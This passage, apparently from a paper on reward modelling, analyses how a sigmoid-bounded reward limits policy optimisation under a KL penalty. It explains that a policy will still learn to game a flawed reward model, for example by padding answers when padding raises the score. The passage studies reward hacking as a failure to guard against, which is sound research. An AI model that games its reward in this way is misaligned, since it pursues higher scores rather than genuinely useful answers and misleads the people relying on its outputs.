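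The sigmoid reward limits the reward for every response, even ones nobody anticipated, which saturation in a training loss does not do. It also works with a reward model trained under any loss. Since the reward stays between 0 and 1, the best policy can't raise the odds of one response over another by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 7 at $\beta=0.5$ but almost 500 million at $\beta=0.05$, so the limit barely constrains the policy when the KL penalty is weak.

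The sigmoid also preserves the order of the responses, so it can't correct a reward model that scores the wrong one higher. If padding an answer raises its score from level with the reference to 1 above it, the reward still rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and the policy will learn to pad. Saturation can also slow useful learning. Once most of the policy's responses score well above the reference, their rewards are close to 1 and barely vary. A developer could then raise $r_0$, for instance by using the policy's own recent responses as the references, but this would restore the incentive to pursue higher scores.
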